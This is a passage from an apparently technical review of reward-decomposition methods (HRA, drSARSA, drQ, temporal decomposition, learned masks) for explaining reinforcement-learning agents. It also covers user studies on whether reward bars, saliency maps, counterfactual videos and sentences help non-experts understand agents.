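Van Seijen and colleagues' hybrid reward architecture (HRA) estimates the parcel component as if the robot will deliver and the charge component as if it will dock. The robot can't do both, so it can't achieve the total of 18. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to HRA finding the best value for each component and then adding, when it should add the components first and then find the best action. The sum of the best values is never smaller than the best total for a single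 action, so HRA overestimates the value of any situation where different components have different best actions.

This can change what the agent does. If the robot can also wait on the landing and the discount factor γ is 0.9, waiting one step seems to be worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 points under HRA, while delivering is worth 10. The robot therefore waits, faces the same choice again, and waits for ever. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. In another of their examples, an agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, one in each open direction. Moving towards one fruit takes it further from the other two, and if γ is above 0.5, HRA gives pushing against the wall a higher value than moving towards any fruit, so the agent stays there indefinitely. When they ran this kind of planning in a maze game with γ at 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there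 until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4 it played almost perfectly, but an agent with so low a γ gives very little weight to distant rewards.

Van Seijen and colleagues themselves stated that acting on HRA's estimates is generally not optimal, and they accepted the loss in exchange for faster learning. They also tried estimating every component as if the agent moved at random. The estimates add up correctly in this version because they are all based on the same behaviour, and it did best in the fruit task. Its explanations would be odd, though, because the bars would describe the future of an agent that moves at random. Laroche and colleagues note that an agent acting on such estimates would avoid crossing a bridge, because a random walk could take it over the edge.

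The second algorithm, drSARSA, comes from Russell and Zimdars. It uses the action the agent actually takes next, including the random actions it takes to explore during training. All the components share one policy, so they add up, and they are accurate for the agent as it behaves in training. But developers usually switch exploration off before they put the agent to use. In the example, drSARSA would give the robot a small charge bar because of docking trips it no longer makes. Juozapaitis and colleagues explain that exploring less during training doesn't solve this, because an explanation compares the chosen action with a rejected one, and the agent can only learn the value of rejected actions by trying them.

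The third, drQ (short for decomposed reward Q-learning), first adds up the components to find the best overall action in the new state:

a⁺ = argmax_a Σ_c Q_c(s′, a)

It then uses a⁺ as the next action for every component. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted this rule from a method for coordinating teams of agents, treating each reward component as a member of the team. They proved that every component estimate Q_c(s, a) converges, with probability 1, to the true future reward of type c under the optimal policy. The proof assumes, as for ordinary Q-learning, that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its corrections shrink at a suitable rate.

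The existing convergence proof for ordinary Q-learning covers only the total. It requires each correction to bring the estimates closer to a fixed answer, and the components have no fixed answer while the best overall action is still changing. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that the best overall action stops changing after a finite number of corrections, after which the usual argument applies to each component. Laroche and colleagues had already described the same idea under the name "empathic planning" and proved that the total is optimal if each component's estimator receives the full state. Without the full state there is no guarantee, but HRA is fast partly because each estimator receives only a small part of it.

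The drQ theorem also applies only to agents that store a separate number for every state and action. Most modern agents use neural networks instead, so the accuracy of their components has to be tested.

### A false explanation in Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues ran such a test in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to compute the true components exactly. Some squares contain cliffs, which deduct 10 points, and others contain gold bars worth 10 points. The grid also has a monster, a nearly worthless treasure chest and a full chest worth 15 points. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a chest ends the game. Under the best policy, the agent goes around a line of cliffs to the full chest and avoids the monster.

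They trained agents with neural-network versions of all three algorithms. The drQ and drSARSA agents learned the best policy, and their component estimates became almost exactly right. The flaw in drSARSA barely mattered in such a simple world. The HRA agent failed to learn the best policy, and its estimates stayed far from the true values.

In one square, directly below the treasure, the HRA agent moved right into a wall instead of up, and kept pushing against the wall until time ran out. Its bars show why. Its estimates for treasure were close to those of the other algorithms, but it also predicted a reward for gold after every action except moving up, which ends the game. For the other actions, the gold estimate was calculated as if the agent would go and fetch the gold next, and the treasure estimate as if it would take the treasure next. With the γ of 0.99 that Juozapaitis and colleagues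 used, delaying even the 15-point treasure by one step lowers its value by only about 0.15 points, so a modest prediction of gold was enough to make moving right score higher than moving up. The agent stayed in the same square, so it faced the same estimates at the next step and made the same choice.

The agent collected neither the gold nor the treasure, but a person who saw the bars for "move right" would naturally conclude that it was making a detour for the gold before collecting the treasure. The bars accurately showed the numbers behind the choice, because HRA adds those estimates and takes the action with the highest total, but the estimates were wrong about what the agent would go on to collect. An expert who knows the algorithm can use such bars to find the fault, as Juozapaitis and colleagues did, but someone without that knowledge has no reason to doubt them.

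A good score doesn't rule this out, because HRA can choose good actions even when its components predict incorrectly what will follow. For example, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used HRA in a highway simulation and checked that the agent learned about as well as it would have with an undivided reward. That check measured only how well the agent drove, so the bars could still have been inaccurate.

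### Why this action and not that one

With two actions and five components, a chart has ten bars, and the reader has to compare them in pairs. Erwig and colleagues therefore subtract one set from the other. Their reward difference explanation of why an agent prefers action a₁ to a₂ is the list of differences

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive Δ_c is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason for a₂. Suppose a delivery robot with more reward components than before picks route A over route B.

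| Component | Route A minus route B |
|---|---|
| On-time delivery | +6 |
| Battery | +3 |
| Smooth ride | +1 |
| Floor damage | −7 |
| Noise | −1 |
| Total | +2 |

Five differences are manageable, but a game-playing agent may have many more. The reward used to train Dota 2 agents, for instance, had over ten types. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the reasons needed to settle the comparison. Juozapaitis and colleagues define it in two parts.

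The first part contains the critical reasons for the chosen action. These are its advantages, taken from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds the sum of its disadvantages. Route A's disadvantages add up to 7 + 1 = 8. On-time delivery gives an advantage of 6, which isn't enough, and adding battery brings the sum to 9. The critical reasons for route A are therefore on-time delivery and battery.

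The second part explains why both critical reasons are needed. Removing the smaller one leaves an advantage of 6, and the critical reasons against are the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than 6. Floor damage, at 7, is enough on its own. In words, the robot takes route A because its estimates favor that route on punctuality and battery use, and both advantages are needed to make up for the extra floor damage.

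If every component favours the chosen action, both parts are empty, because there is nothing to outweigh. When the decision is close, the explanation may have to include every reason on the list, in which case the method doesn't shorten what the reader has to read.

Erwig and colleagues tried their original version, which had only the first part, on an agent that collects fruit on a grid where lightning may strike. The reward had nine components, one for lightning and one for each fruit. In one situation, moving right had disadvantages totaling 0.20 compared with moving up, but three fruits worth a combined 0.22 outweighed them. Compared with moving left, the disadvantages totaled about 0.12, and a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed them. Across all pairs of actions, one reason was enough in the vast majority of cases. This result measures how short the explanations are, not whether people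 understood them.

Reward difference explanations are short partly because they compare only two actions and rely on the agent's own predictions for the rest. The earlier minimal explanations that Khan, Poupart and Black proposed in 2009 had to prove that an action was better than all the alternatives, and they assigned the worst possible value to any reason they left out. With a reward difference explanation, someone who learns why the robot prefers A to B still doesn't know why it rejected C, and whoever picks the comparison decides what the explanation covers.

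The critical reasons against are probably the most useful part for people trying to judge an objective. The explanation is "sufficient" only in that it accounts for the robot's preference. A user who learns that the robot accepts 7 points of floor damage to arrive earlier and save battery may well object to that tradeoff, which a list of advantages alone wouldn't show.

### What the bars revealed in Lunar Lander

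In the simulation Lunar Lander, an agent has to land a spacecraft by firing its engines. The agent gets 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing, with smaller penalties for using fuel. It also gets shaping rewards, which designers add to guide an agent that would otherwise take too long to succeed by chance. These depend on the craft's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground. Juozapaitis and colleagues made each of these rewards and penalties a separate component.

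The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land reliably, but the bars showed that the shaping rewards governed almost every decision. In a typical case near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine consisted of speed and distance from the pad. The rewards for landing and crashing hardly affected the choice.

This is the closest these case studies come to exposing a wrong objective. The agent behaved well, so nobody watching it would have seen a problem. But its good landings depended on rewards its designers had added only to aid training, and those rewards might lead it to act differently if, for example, there were an obstacle beside the pad. The bars can't show that this would happen, but they give designers a reason to test for it.

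The HRA agent never learned to land. It flew out of the frame or toppled over, and its bars suggested why. It preferred leaving the engines off to firing them because it expected lower penalties for fuel, speed and instability, and a quick crash ended all three. The components also exposed a numerical fault, since HRA predicted large positive totals for penalties that can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network, had produced small positive values early in training, which later corrections amplified. This mistake would have been very hard to notice in an undivided Q-value, which can be positive or negative.

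MacGlashan and colleagues, at Sony AI, extended decomposition to agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. The simplest version of their agent performed worse than an ordinary agent because it had to learn many predictions instead of one. After two corrections, it matched the ordinary agent across eight benchmark tasks, so decomposition does not have to reduce performance.

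They also found that even accurate bars can mislead, because a tall bar may have no bearing on the decision. Suppose the delivery robot gets 100 points for any completed delivery. Every route then has a delivery bar of 100, far taller than all the others, though it doesn't help the robot choose between routes. A reward difference explanation removes the problem for two actions, since 100 minus 100 is zero. For a continuous range of actions, MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's influence, which is how much leaving it out changes the direction in which the agent would adjust its action.

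In Lunar Lander, they too found that shaping rewards kept a large influence throughout training, and they suspected that the agent relied on them too much. In another task, where a simulated two-legged robot walks over obstacles, the reward for moving forward had the most influence almost all the way. At the edge of a pit, however, the penalty for falling had the most influence until the robot had steadied itself. Tracking influence over time can therefore help identify the few moments in a long run that most need explaining.

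They also warn about "what if" questions. Suppose a user comparing routes A and B asks what the robot would do if floor damage counted double. Doubling the floor-damage bar from −7 to −14 turns A's lead of 2 points into a deficit of 5, which suggests that the robot would switch to B. But the bars are estimates for a robot that keeps behaving as it learned to under the old weights. After retraining, it might still take route A but steer around the wood. Component estimates can show how the current robot would score under other priorities, but not how a robot trained on those priorities would behave.

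### Splitting the reward by time

Components show what kind of reward an agent expects, but not when it expects it. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) split the Q-value by time step instead. In their example, which uses a discount factor of 0.95, a drone can fly down and pick up four coins worth 1 point each, one after another, or fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points.

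| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (treasure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points. The drone goes down only because the coins arrive sooner, so discounting reduces their value less. Reward bars for coins and treasure would show 3.52 against 3.26 and lead people to think the drone values coins more. Splitting the reward by time shows the effect of the discount factor.

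The method, which Towers and colleagues call temporal reward decomposition, gives the agent's network N + 1 outputs instead of one. The first N predict the reward at each of the next N steps, and the last predicts all the reward after that. The outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value, for the same reason that components do. In long games, the network can group steps together, which takes fewer outputs but makes the timing of rewards less exact. With groups of two, the downward route becomes 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81. The researchers didn't have to train agents from scratch. They retrained existing agents for Atari video games, and the retrained agents scored close to the originals.

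This split needs no names, so it avoids one of the main weaknesses of reward components. It also loses their main advantage, because people can't tell from "3.26 points in four steps" what the points are for. The two approaches can be combined. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) predicts outcomes for each future step and can also separate the reward components. It does this for both the chosen action and rejected ones, so people can compare them step by step. For readers without technical knowledge, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) uses a language model to summarize the predicted rewards briefly in words.

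### Linking components to what the agent sees

A bar for floor damage doesn't show which floor the agent is reacting to. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) address this by learning a mask for each component, a filter that lets through only some of what the agent observes. They train each mask to let through enough to predict its component of the reward, with as little else as possible and as little overlap as possible with the other masks.

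One of Lu and colleagues' test cases was the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer protects carrots. The farmer gets 0.8 points for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling in a hole. They first trained an agent with ordinary reward decomposition and used a standard technique to highlight the parts of the screen that affected each Q-value. For the hole-filling reward, it highlighted the scoreboard, which reverses cause and effect because the score changes as a result of filling the hole. The learned masks picked out the farmer and the gopher instead.

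To check whether the masks captured what mattered, the researchers compared the agent's choices when it received only the masked observations with its choices when it received the full ones. The choices matched about 85% of the time in Gopher and 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, so the masks left out something that mattered in about a third of Ms. Pac-Man decisions. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to rewards that depend on each other. Pac-Man can only eat ghosts after swallowing an energy pill, so a pill matters far more than the single point it earns. This can also make ordinary bars puzzling to anyone who doesn't know the rules, because the tallest bar may correctly be the one for ghosts when the agent is heading for a pill.

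The masks for these results came from a version of the method that receives only the total reward and learns to divide it. This would help with the many systems whose designers never kept the components separate. But the learned components have no names. In Gopher, the researchers had to inspect the two components afterwards to identify them. Component zero turned out to be the gopher reward, whereas in the game's own numbering zero is the reward for filling holes. Identifying two well-understood rewards is quick, but identifying ten components that match nothing in particular would be guesswork.

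*VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) fits a simple formula while an agent learns. The formula predicts future reward from readable features of the situation and is used to give the agent extra guidance. In a simulated taxi task, having the passenger on board emerged as an important subgoal, although nobody had marked it as one. The result was easy to read because the features already had meanings, but someone still has to supply such features.

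### Who chooses the components and their names

Van Seijen and colleagues observe that there are infinitely many ways to split a reward function into parts that add up to it. They chose theirs to be easy to learn. Someone who wants to explain an agent needs parts that mean something to the reader, and many splits that add up correctly don't have such parts. Milani and colleagues note that the designer of the explanation chooses the split before the agent starts learning, so the designer decides what users will later be able to ask about.

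The choice of components can completely hide a conflict. Suppose the designers had combined on-time delivery and floor damage into one component called "trip quality" when comparing routes A and B. The difference for that component would be 6 − 7 = −1. Route A's disadvantages would then total only 2 points, one for trip quality and one for noise, and battery alone would outweigh them. In the minimal explanation, the robot would appear to give up a little trip quality to save battery. The reward function, the Q-values and the decision would be unchanged, but the serious floor damage would no longer appear in the explanation. A split is safer if it never combines effects that can favor different actions.

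Names can mislead even when the split is reasonable. Suppose the designers of the faulty hall reward use the name "floor damage" for its penalty on steps in the hall. The robot then chooses between the stone hall and the parquet library in the new building.

| Component | Library | Hall | Library minus hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −10 | −8 | −2 |
| Battery | −5 | −4 | −1 |
| "Floor damage" | 0 | −12 | +12 |
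| Total | −15 | −24 | +9 |

The robot drives over the parquet, and the critical reason listed for its choice is that it avoids floor damage. Every number is correct, and drQ would learn exactly these values. But the explanation is the opposite of what is happening, because the label describes what the designers meant to penalize rather than what they did penalize. A user standing in the library might notice the contradiction, but one who reads the chart in an office would find it reassuring.

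Plain wording, such as "steps in the entrance hall", helps here too, and designers can put their purpose in a separate note. Recent practice is mixed. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) scores the actions of attacking players with three components: shot value, possession termination adjustment and attacking-third ball occupancy. The last name plainly describes something measurable, but most fans would need the second explained. The researchers also set the weights on the three components by hand, based on how important they judged each one to be.

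Language models now do some of the naming. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model a reward function's code and a short description of the system, then instructs it to rewrite the code to return separate components, each with a concise name. This saves labour and allows people to split a reward written as a single formula. They can easily check that the components still add up to the original reward by running both versions, but there is no similar test for the names. A model given a comment about protecting floors next to the hall penalty could easily repeat the designers' mistake. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gives a language model the outputs of a robot's decomposition, which makes for easier reading but adds another step at which a label can turn into a claim about the world.

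Researchers also continue to split rewards for training, separately from work on explanation. Terzolo and Sinha (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, divide a language-model agent's reward among a fixed list of subtasks, so that training can credit each part of a long job separately. Components chosen this way could later serve as explanations, but nobody chose them to be clear to non-experts.

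A concern that the designers forgot, such as the robot parking in front of fire doors, has no bar. Shortened explanations make such gaps harder to spot. The minimal explanation of route A leaves out noise because it was too small to matter, and fire doors because the reward doesn't include them, but a reader can't tell these two cases apart. Printing the full list of components beside the short explanation would show the difference, but only to a reader who had already thought of fire doors.

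## What people learn from reward-component displays

Juozapaitis and colleagues found faults in their agents by reading reward bars, but they had built those agents and knew the algorithms, unlike most people who will see such bars. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants weren't typical of the public, since about half were studying engineering and 97 had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games. A longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds results on workload and on how participants reached their answers.

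The researchers built a simple strategy game for the experiment. The agent controls a tank surrounded by friendly and enemy objects in four quadrants, and it must attack one of them every turn. It gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when it or its friends do. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the game ends when it dies. The agent's reward has six components, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

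Everyone watched the same 14 decisions. A control group saw only the map, the agent's action and the score. A second group also saw reward bars, a third also saw saliency maps, and a fourth saw both. There were 24 bars on the screen, one for each of the six components under each of the four actions. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. To make them, the program changed one property of an object, for instance turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the estimates moved.

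At each decision, people first predicted which object the agent would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation. The bars could therefore help only with later predictions, by teaching people something general about the agent. After the last decision, everyone described in their own words how the agent worked.

### Describing the agent

The researchers scored these descriptions against a rubric. They gave 25 points for each of four basic ideas: that the agent behaves consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for subtler observations and deducted a few points for most mistakes.

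People who saw both bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group, by about 23 points (p = 0.005). Neither bars alone nor maps alone gave a significant advantage over no explanation. But when Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, the 62 people who had seen bars, with or without maps, outscored the 62 who hadn't (p = 0.0123). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.0858).

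A good part of the bars' advantage may come from a single idea. Of the people who had seen bars, 36 mentioned that the agent tries to maximize its score, compared with 10 of those who hadn't. Mentioning this was worth 25 points, so the difference alone gives the people who saw bars an average lead of about 10 points. But the tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so people who mentioned the idea two hours later could have worked it out from the bars or remembered it from the tutorial.

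The bars also seem to have made up for a lack of gaming experience. The correlation between gaming experience and description quality was 0.44 in the control group but −0.02 among people who saw only bars. Each group had about 30 people, so these figures are rough.

Although the bars helped, people who saw them reported more mental demand on the NASA workload questionnaire than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), a difference of about half a standard deviation.

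### Predicting the next move

The predictions show no such overall benefit. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the best-performing group changed from one decision to the next. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At two others, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At one of these, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of three similar forts, and everyone who had seen only bars got it wrong. The agent's own health probably mattered there, and the saliency maps showed this better than the bars did.

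The bars did help when an enemy tank was on the map. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, but most people expected it to attack, because the tank was weak or was threatening a friendly city. At one such decision, only 19 people predicted correctly, and 13 of them had seen bars. None of the six components refers to tanks, which may be why the agent ignored them. People who noticed the pattern could predict the agent better, but their predictions don't show whether they thought it was right to leave a city under fire. Anderson and colleagues asked people at every decision about any misbehaviour they had seen, but measured understanding by the predictions and the final descriptions.

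At three decisions, the group with both bars and maps had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. At one of them, a member of the control group reasoned correctly that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both bars and maps tried to account for everything they had seen and rejected this simple answer. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision, showing both added more time than the sum of what bars alone and maps alone added. This was partly because the group with both could look at four rows of saliency maps, one for each possible action, while the group with only maps had one row.

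Participants' written reasons suggest another drawback. People with bars often made predictions by imagining what the next set of bars would look like. Those who had only bars did this 3.5 times on average in 14 decisions, compared with once for those who had only saliency maps. They also referred less often to what was on the map in front of them (9.1 times, against 11.6 in the control group). Anderson and colleagues suspect that they may have spent too much of their limited time looking at the bars. Imagining the next bars is sensible for someone who can do it accurately, but a person who can work out 24 future bars has little need for the display.

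How predictions were scored may have hidden some of the benefit. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, argue that marking each prediction right or wrong discards too much information. If the agent slightly prefers one fort to another, a person who picks the second fort has understood more than someone who picks a friendly town, but both score zero. They propose partial credit based on the agent's values and ranking of the actions. They apply it to the original tank data and to a new experiment in which 86 people predicted moves in a game with 36 squares, where a right-or-wrong score is even less informative. The tank analysis uses the same participants as the original study, so it can refine that result but not replicate it.

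### The agent that expected to harm its friends

The tank agent had a fault the researchers called paranoia. Its bars showed large expected penalties for damage to friends, even for actions that attacked an enemy, although the trained agent apparently never attacked a friend when it had an alternative.

The fault came from the learning method Anderson and colleagues used, drSARSA, because its estimates include the random actions of training. By the end of training, the agent still chose at random about one time in ten. On a map with two friends and two enemies, half of those random attacks would hit a friend, and the penalties stayed in the estimates after the attacks had stopped.

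The reward penalised the agent for harming friends, as the designers intended. But the agent wrongly forecast how often it would harm them, and such an error can distort behaviour even when the reward is right. The agent predicted a risk of hurting friends on every extra turn it stayed alive, which gave it a reason to prefer a shorter life.

Only eight people mentioned the problem in their final descriptions, and all eight were in the half of participants who had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance of this happening would be about 3 in 1,000. That figure makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers picked this observation from a list of 18 after seeing that it differed between groups. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have found the problem without the bars, because it was in numbers that only the bars displayed.

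The other 54 people who saw bars did not mention it. Some may have noticed it but left it out because the final question asked how the agent worked, not what was wrong with it. But they had spent up to two hours with the agent and could see the misleading bars without opening a menu.

People can also notice a fault without diagnosing it correctly. The highest-scoring participant saw that the agent gave a positive value to its own destruction, and attributed this to how heavily it weighted possible damage to friends. That is a natural reading of a tall negative bar, but a designer who accepted it might reduce the penalty for harming friends, which would spoil a correct reward when the error was in the agent's estimate. A bar's height doesn't show which of the two is at fault, because a large but unlikely penalty and a small but certain one can produce bars of the same height.

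### Ranking an agent's priorities

Reward bars worked much better when researchers asked people what an agent prioritizes most. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues recruited 164 people for each of two experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They stated no requirement about participants' AI training. After they excluded people who failed an attention check or rushed, 127 remained in the highway simulation experiment and 159 in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment.

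The highway agents earned points in different proportions for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. The agent called Fast and Furious, for example, got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for the right lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent.

The experiment varied whether people saw reward bars and how the researchers chose which moments to show. Half the groups saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects situations where the choice of action greatly affects the agent's expected reward. The rest saw moments drawn at random from the agent's runs. People without bars watched a short video of each moment. People with bars saw a still image, because a chart of a single instant is hard to read beside a video.

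In both experiments, people who saw bars ranked the priorities more accurately than people who saw videos. On the highway, every comparison between a group with bars and a group without was significant, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.018, most of them from one-sided tests. In Ms. Pac-Man, all the p-values were below 0.001. HIGHLIGHTS led to more accurate rankings than random moments did only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for people who had no bars (p = 0.002). Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall.

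People still made many mistakes. Asked whether Fast and Furious gave higher priority to speed or lane changes, 55% of people with bars and HIGHLIGHTS answered correctly, as did 44% of those with bars and random moments. Among people who saw videos without bars, 26% answered correctly with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% without. Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so the videos may have misled people, perhaps because a fast car keeps changing lanes to overtake. The gap between 55% and 44% could easily be due to chance, although Septon and colleagues take it as a sign that combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS helps when two priorities are close.

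They also suggest that reward bars may have been too well suited to the task, and the Ms. Pac-Man experiment supports this. For each scene, the display showed four bars, one per component, for the action the agent chose. Participants had to say which of two components mattered more to the agent. One participant explained that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills", which describes reading the answer off the tallest bar.

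The answers counted as correct were partly based on the same Q-values as the charts. The reward weights don't show what a Pac-Man agent prefers. A normal pill is worth the fewest points, but there are so many of them that an agent with no special weighting concentrates on pills. The researchers therefore decided what each agent preferred by observing its actions and Q-values over several games. To that extent, the experiment tested whether people could read from a chart what the researchers had read from the underlying figures. That is useful to know, but it tests whether the charts are legible more than whether they give people insight into the agent.

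### Showing what would have happened instead

A bar shows the reward an agent expects from an action, but not what the action leads to. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tried showing the outcome directly. Their method, COViz, takes a moment in a run, makes the agent perform its second-best action once, and then lets it drive normally for a few more steps. A video shows the real car in green and the alternative car in red, moving apart from the same starting point.

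In two experiments, people again compared agents' priorities in the highway simulation. The three agents had the same reward values as three of the earlier ones. Participants came from Mechanical Turk and on average rated their own knowledge of AI as low. In the first experiment, each person saw one type of explanation, and 115 people remained after exclusions. In the second, 49 people tried three types in turn.

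| Explanation | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | not tested |
| Alternative outcomes (COViz) | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and alternative outcomes | 64% | 63% |

In both experiments, people did better with bars and alternative outcomes together than with either alone (p < 0.001). Bars alone and alternative outcomes alone did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than guessing, which is true if people could again answer that the agent was indifferent, because a guess would then be right about a third of the time. In that case, people who saw only the bars did only modestly better than chance.

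Adding a video helped here, while adding saliency maps to the tank game overwhelmed people, partly because the bars and the video gave different information about the same choice. The bars gave the expected reward, and the video showed what the car did to get it. The combination helped most with an agent whose two strongest preferences, keeping right and changing lanes, are easy to confuse because a car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand one. Participants also had only four scenes per agent and could go back to the explanations while answering. The description of the displays suggests that the combined version had bars for both actions, while the version with only bars covered just the chosen one. If so, some of the gain may come from being able to compare the two actions component by component.

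In the second experiment, the combination always came last, when people had the most practice. The first experiment didn't have this weakness and gave almost the same figures, so practice is unlikely to explain the result.

In the second experiment, the combination helped participants most, but 26 of the 49 ranked it last, and one called it too confusing. The alternative outcomes produced the fewest correct answers, yet 28 participants ranked them first, so a company that chose its display by customer survey would have picked the least effective one. Ratings of satisfaction and confidence hardly differed between the explanations.

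How well COViz works also depends on which moments it shows. A car that makes one unplanned lane change can often undo it a second later, so the red and green cars end up in the same place. The researchers first chose moments by the difference between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but the two paths were almost identical. They switched to moments where the alternative still left the agent worse off several steps later. When they repeated the study with moments sampled by how often they occur, all the explanations worked about equally well for informative moments, but only the combination did better than chance for uninformative ones.

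### Putting reward sources into sentences

Some people prefer sentences to charts. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that generates sentences about which rewards and penalties lie along a route. Suppose a robot goes down around a wall when its user expected it to go up. The robot could report that "down" has the higher Q-value, which is correct but of little use. The method instead produces an explanation such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer".

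The sentences come from influence predictors, which are extra models trained alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. Each predictor moves its estimate for source c towards

|r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where |r_c| is the size of the reward just received from that source, regardless of sign, and the second term is the largest discounted influence available from the next state. The result is high near the stairs and low far away from them. To compare two routes, the program averages each influence along the agent's route and along the user's alternative, then fills in a sentence about the sources that differ.

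The HRA algorithm also calculates its components by taking the maximum separately for each source, which can ruin its agent's behaviour. Here the agent never acts on the influence predictors, so they can't ruin its behaviour, but they can misdescribe it. In a small grid world, adding the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones matched the agent's actual action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in places where at least one influence was strong.

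Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the sentences on 81 people recruited through Prolific. They describe the participants as non-experts but don't report screening them for AI training. On each of three maps, participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some coloured shapes on the maps carried a penalty, but participants didn't know which. For the first prediction, the program assigned the penalty after each person had answered, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. Only the other two predictions counted towards the results.

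| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Sentences about reward sources | 86% (18 of 21) |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Heat map of expected reward | 63% (12 of 19) |
| None | 55% (11 of 20) |

People given the sentences did significantly better than people given no explanation (p < 0.05), but not significantly better than those given Q-values or the heat map. With about 20 people in each group, a difference of four correct answers is too small to show whether the sentences work better. The evidence on how people used the explanations is clearer. In their written reasons, 71% of people given the sentences used the kind of information the sentences contained, compared with 28% of those given Q-values and 21% of those given heat maps. People given Q-values or heat maps still relied heavily on what they had seen the agent do before, and those given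 Q-values often mentioned where the goal was. Overall, the reasons from these two groups resembled those of people given no explanation.

A typical sentence in the experiment warned that a route passed through regions influenced by "dangerous blue obstacles". This gave people the one fact they needed for the next two maps, which the Q-values left out. This advantage of naming reward sources explains the result better than the fact that the explanation was in words.

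But the word "dangerous" can mislead in the same way as the "floor damage" label on the hall reward. The only harm the blue shapes did was to take a point from the agent and end the run, and for other participants a different colour carried the penalty. People would have predicted the agent's behaviour equally well if its designers had penalized the wrong shape by mistake. Phrases like "I fear" and "feels safer" add to the risk because they make a number in the reward sound like good judgement.

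The researchers also applied the method to Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, using 15 influence predictors for things like collecting wood, building tools and staying healthy. Together, the influences matched the agent's own estimates with an average error of 3%. The researchers report no tests of these longer explanations on people, so it is unclear whether readers can follow sentences about many competing influences.

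### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from differences in what they asked people to do. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates predicting an agent's next action from identifying its goal, and points out that an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions on the way to one goal. A person may understand many of those decisions without being able to say what they are for. Conversely, people in the tank game who knew that the agent's goal was to score points still couldn't tell which fort it would attack.

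| Experiment | Bars per decision | Task | Effect of bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank game | 24 | Predict the next target | Helped at some decisions, not at others |
| Tank game | 24 | Describe how the agent works | Better than no bars (p = 0.0123) |
| Highway, Septon and colleagues | 15 | Compare priorities | Better than videos (p < 0.02) |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues | 4 | Compare priorities | Better than videos (p < 0.001) |

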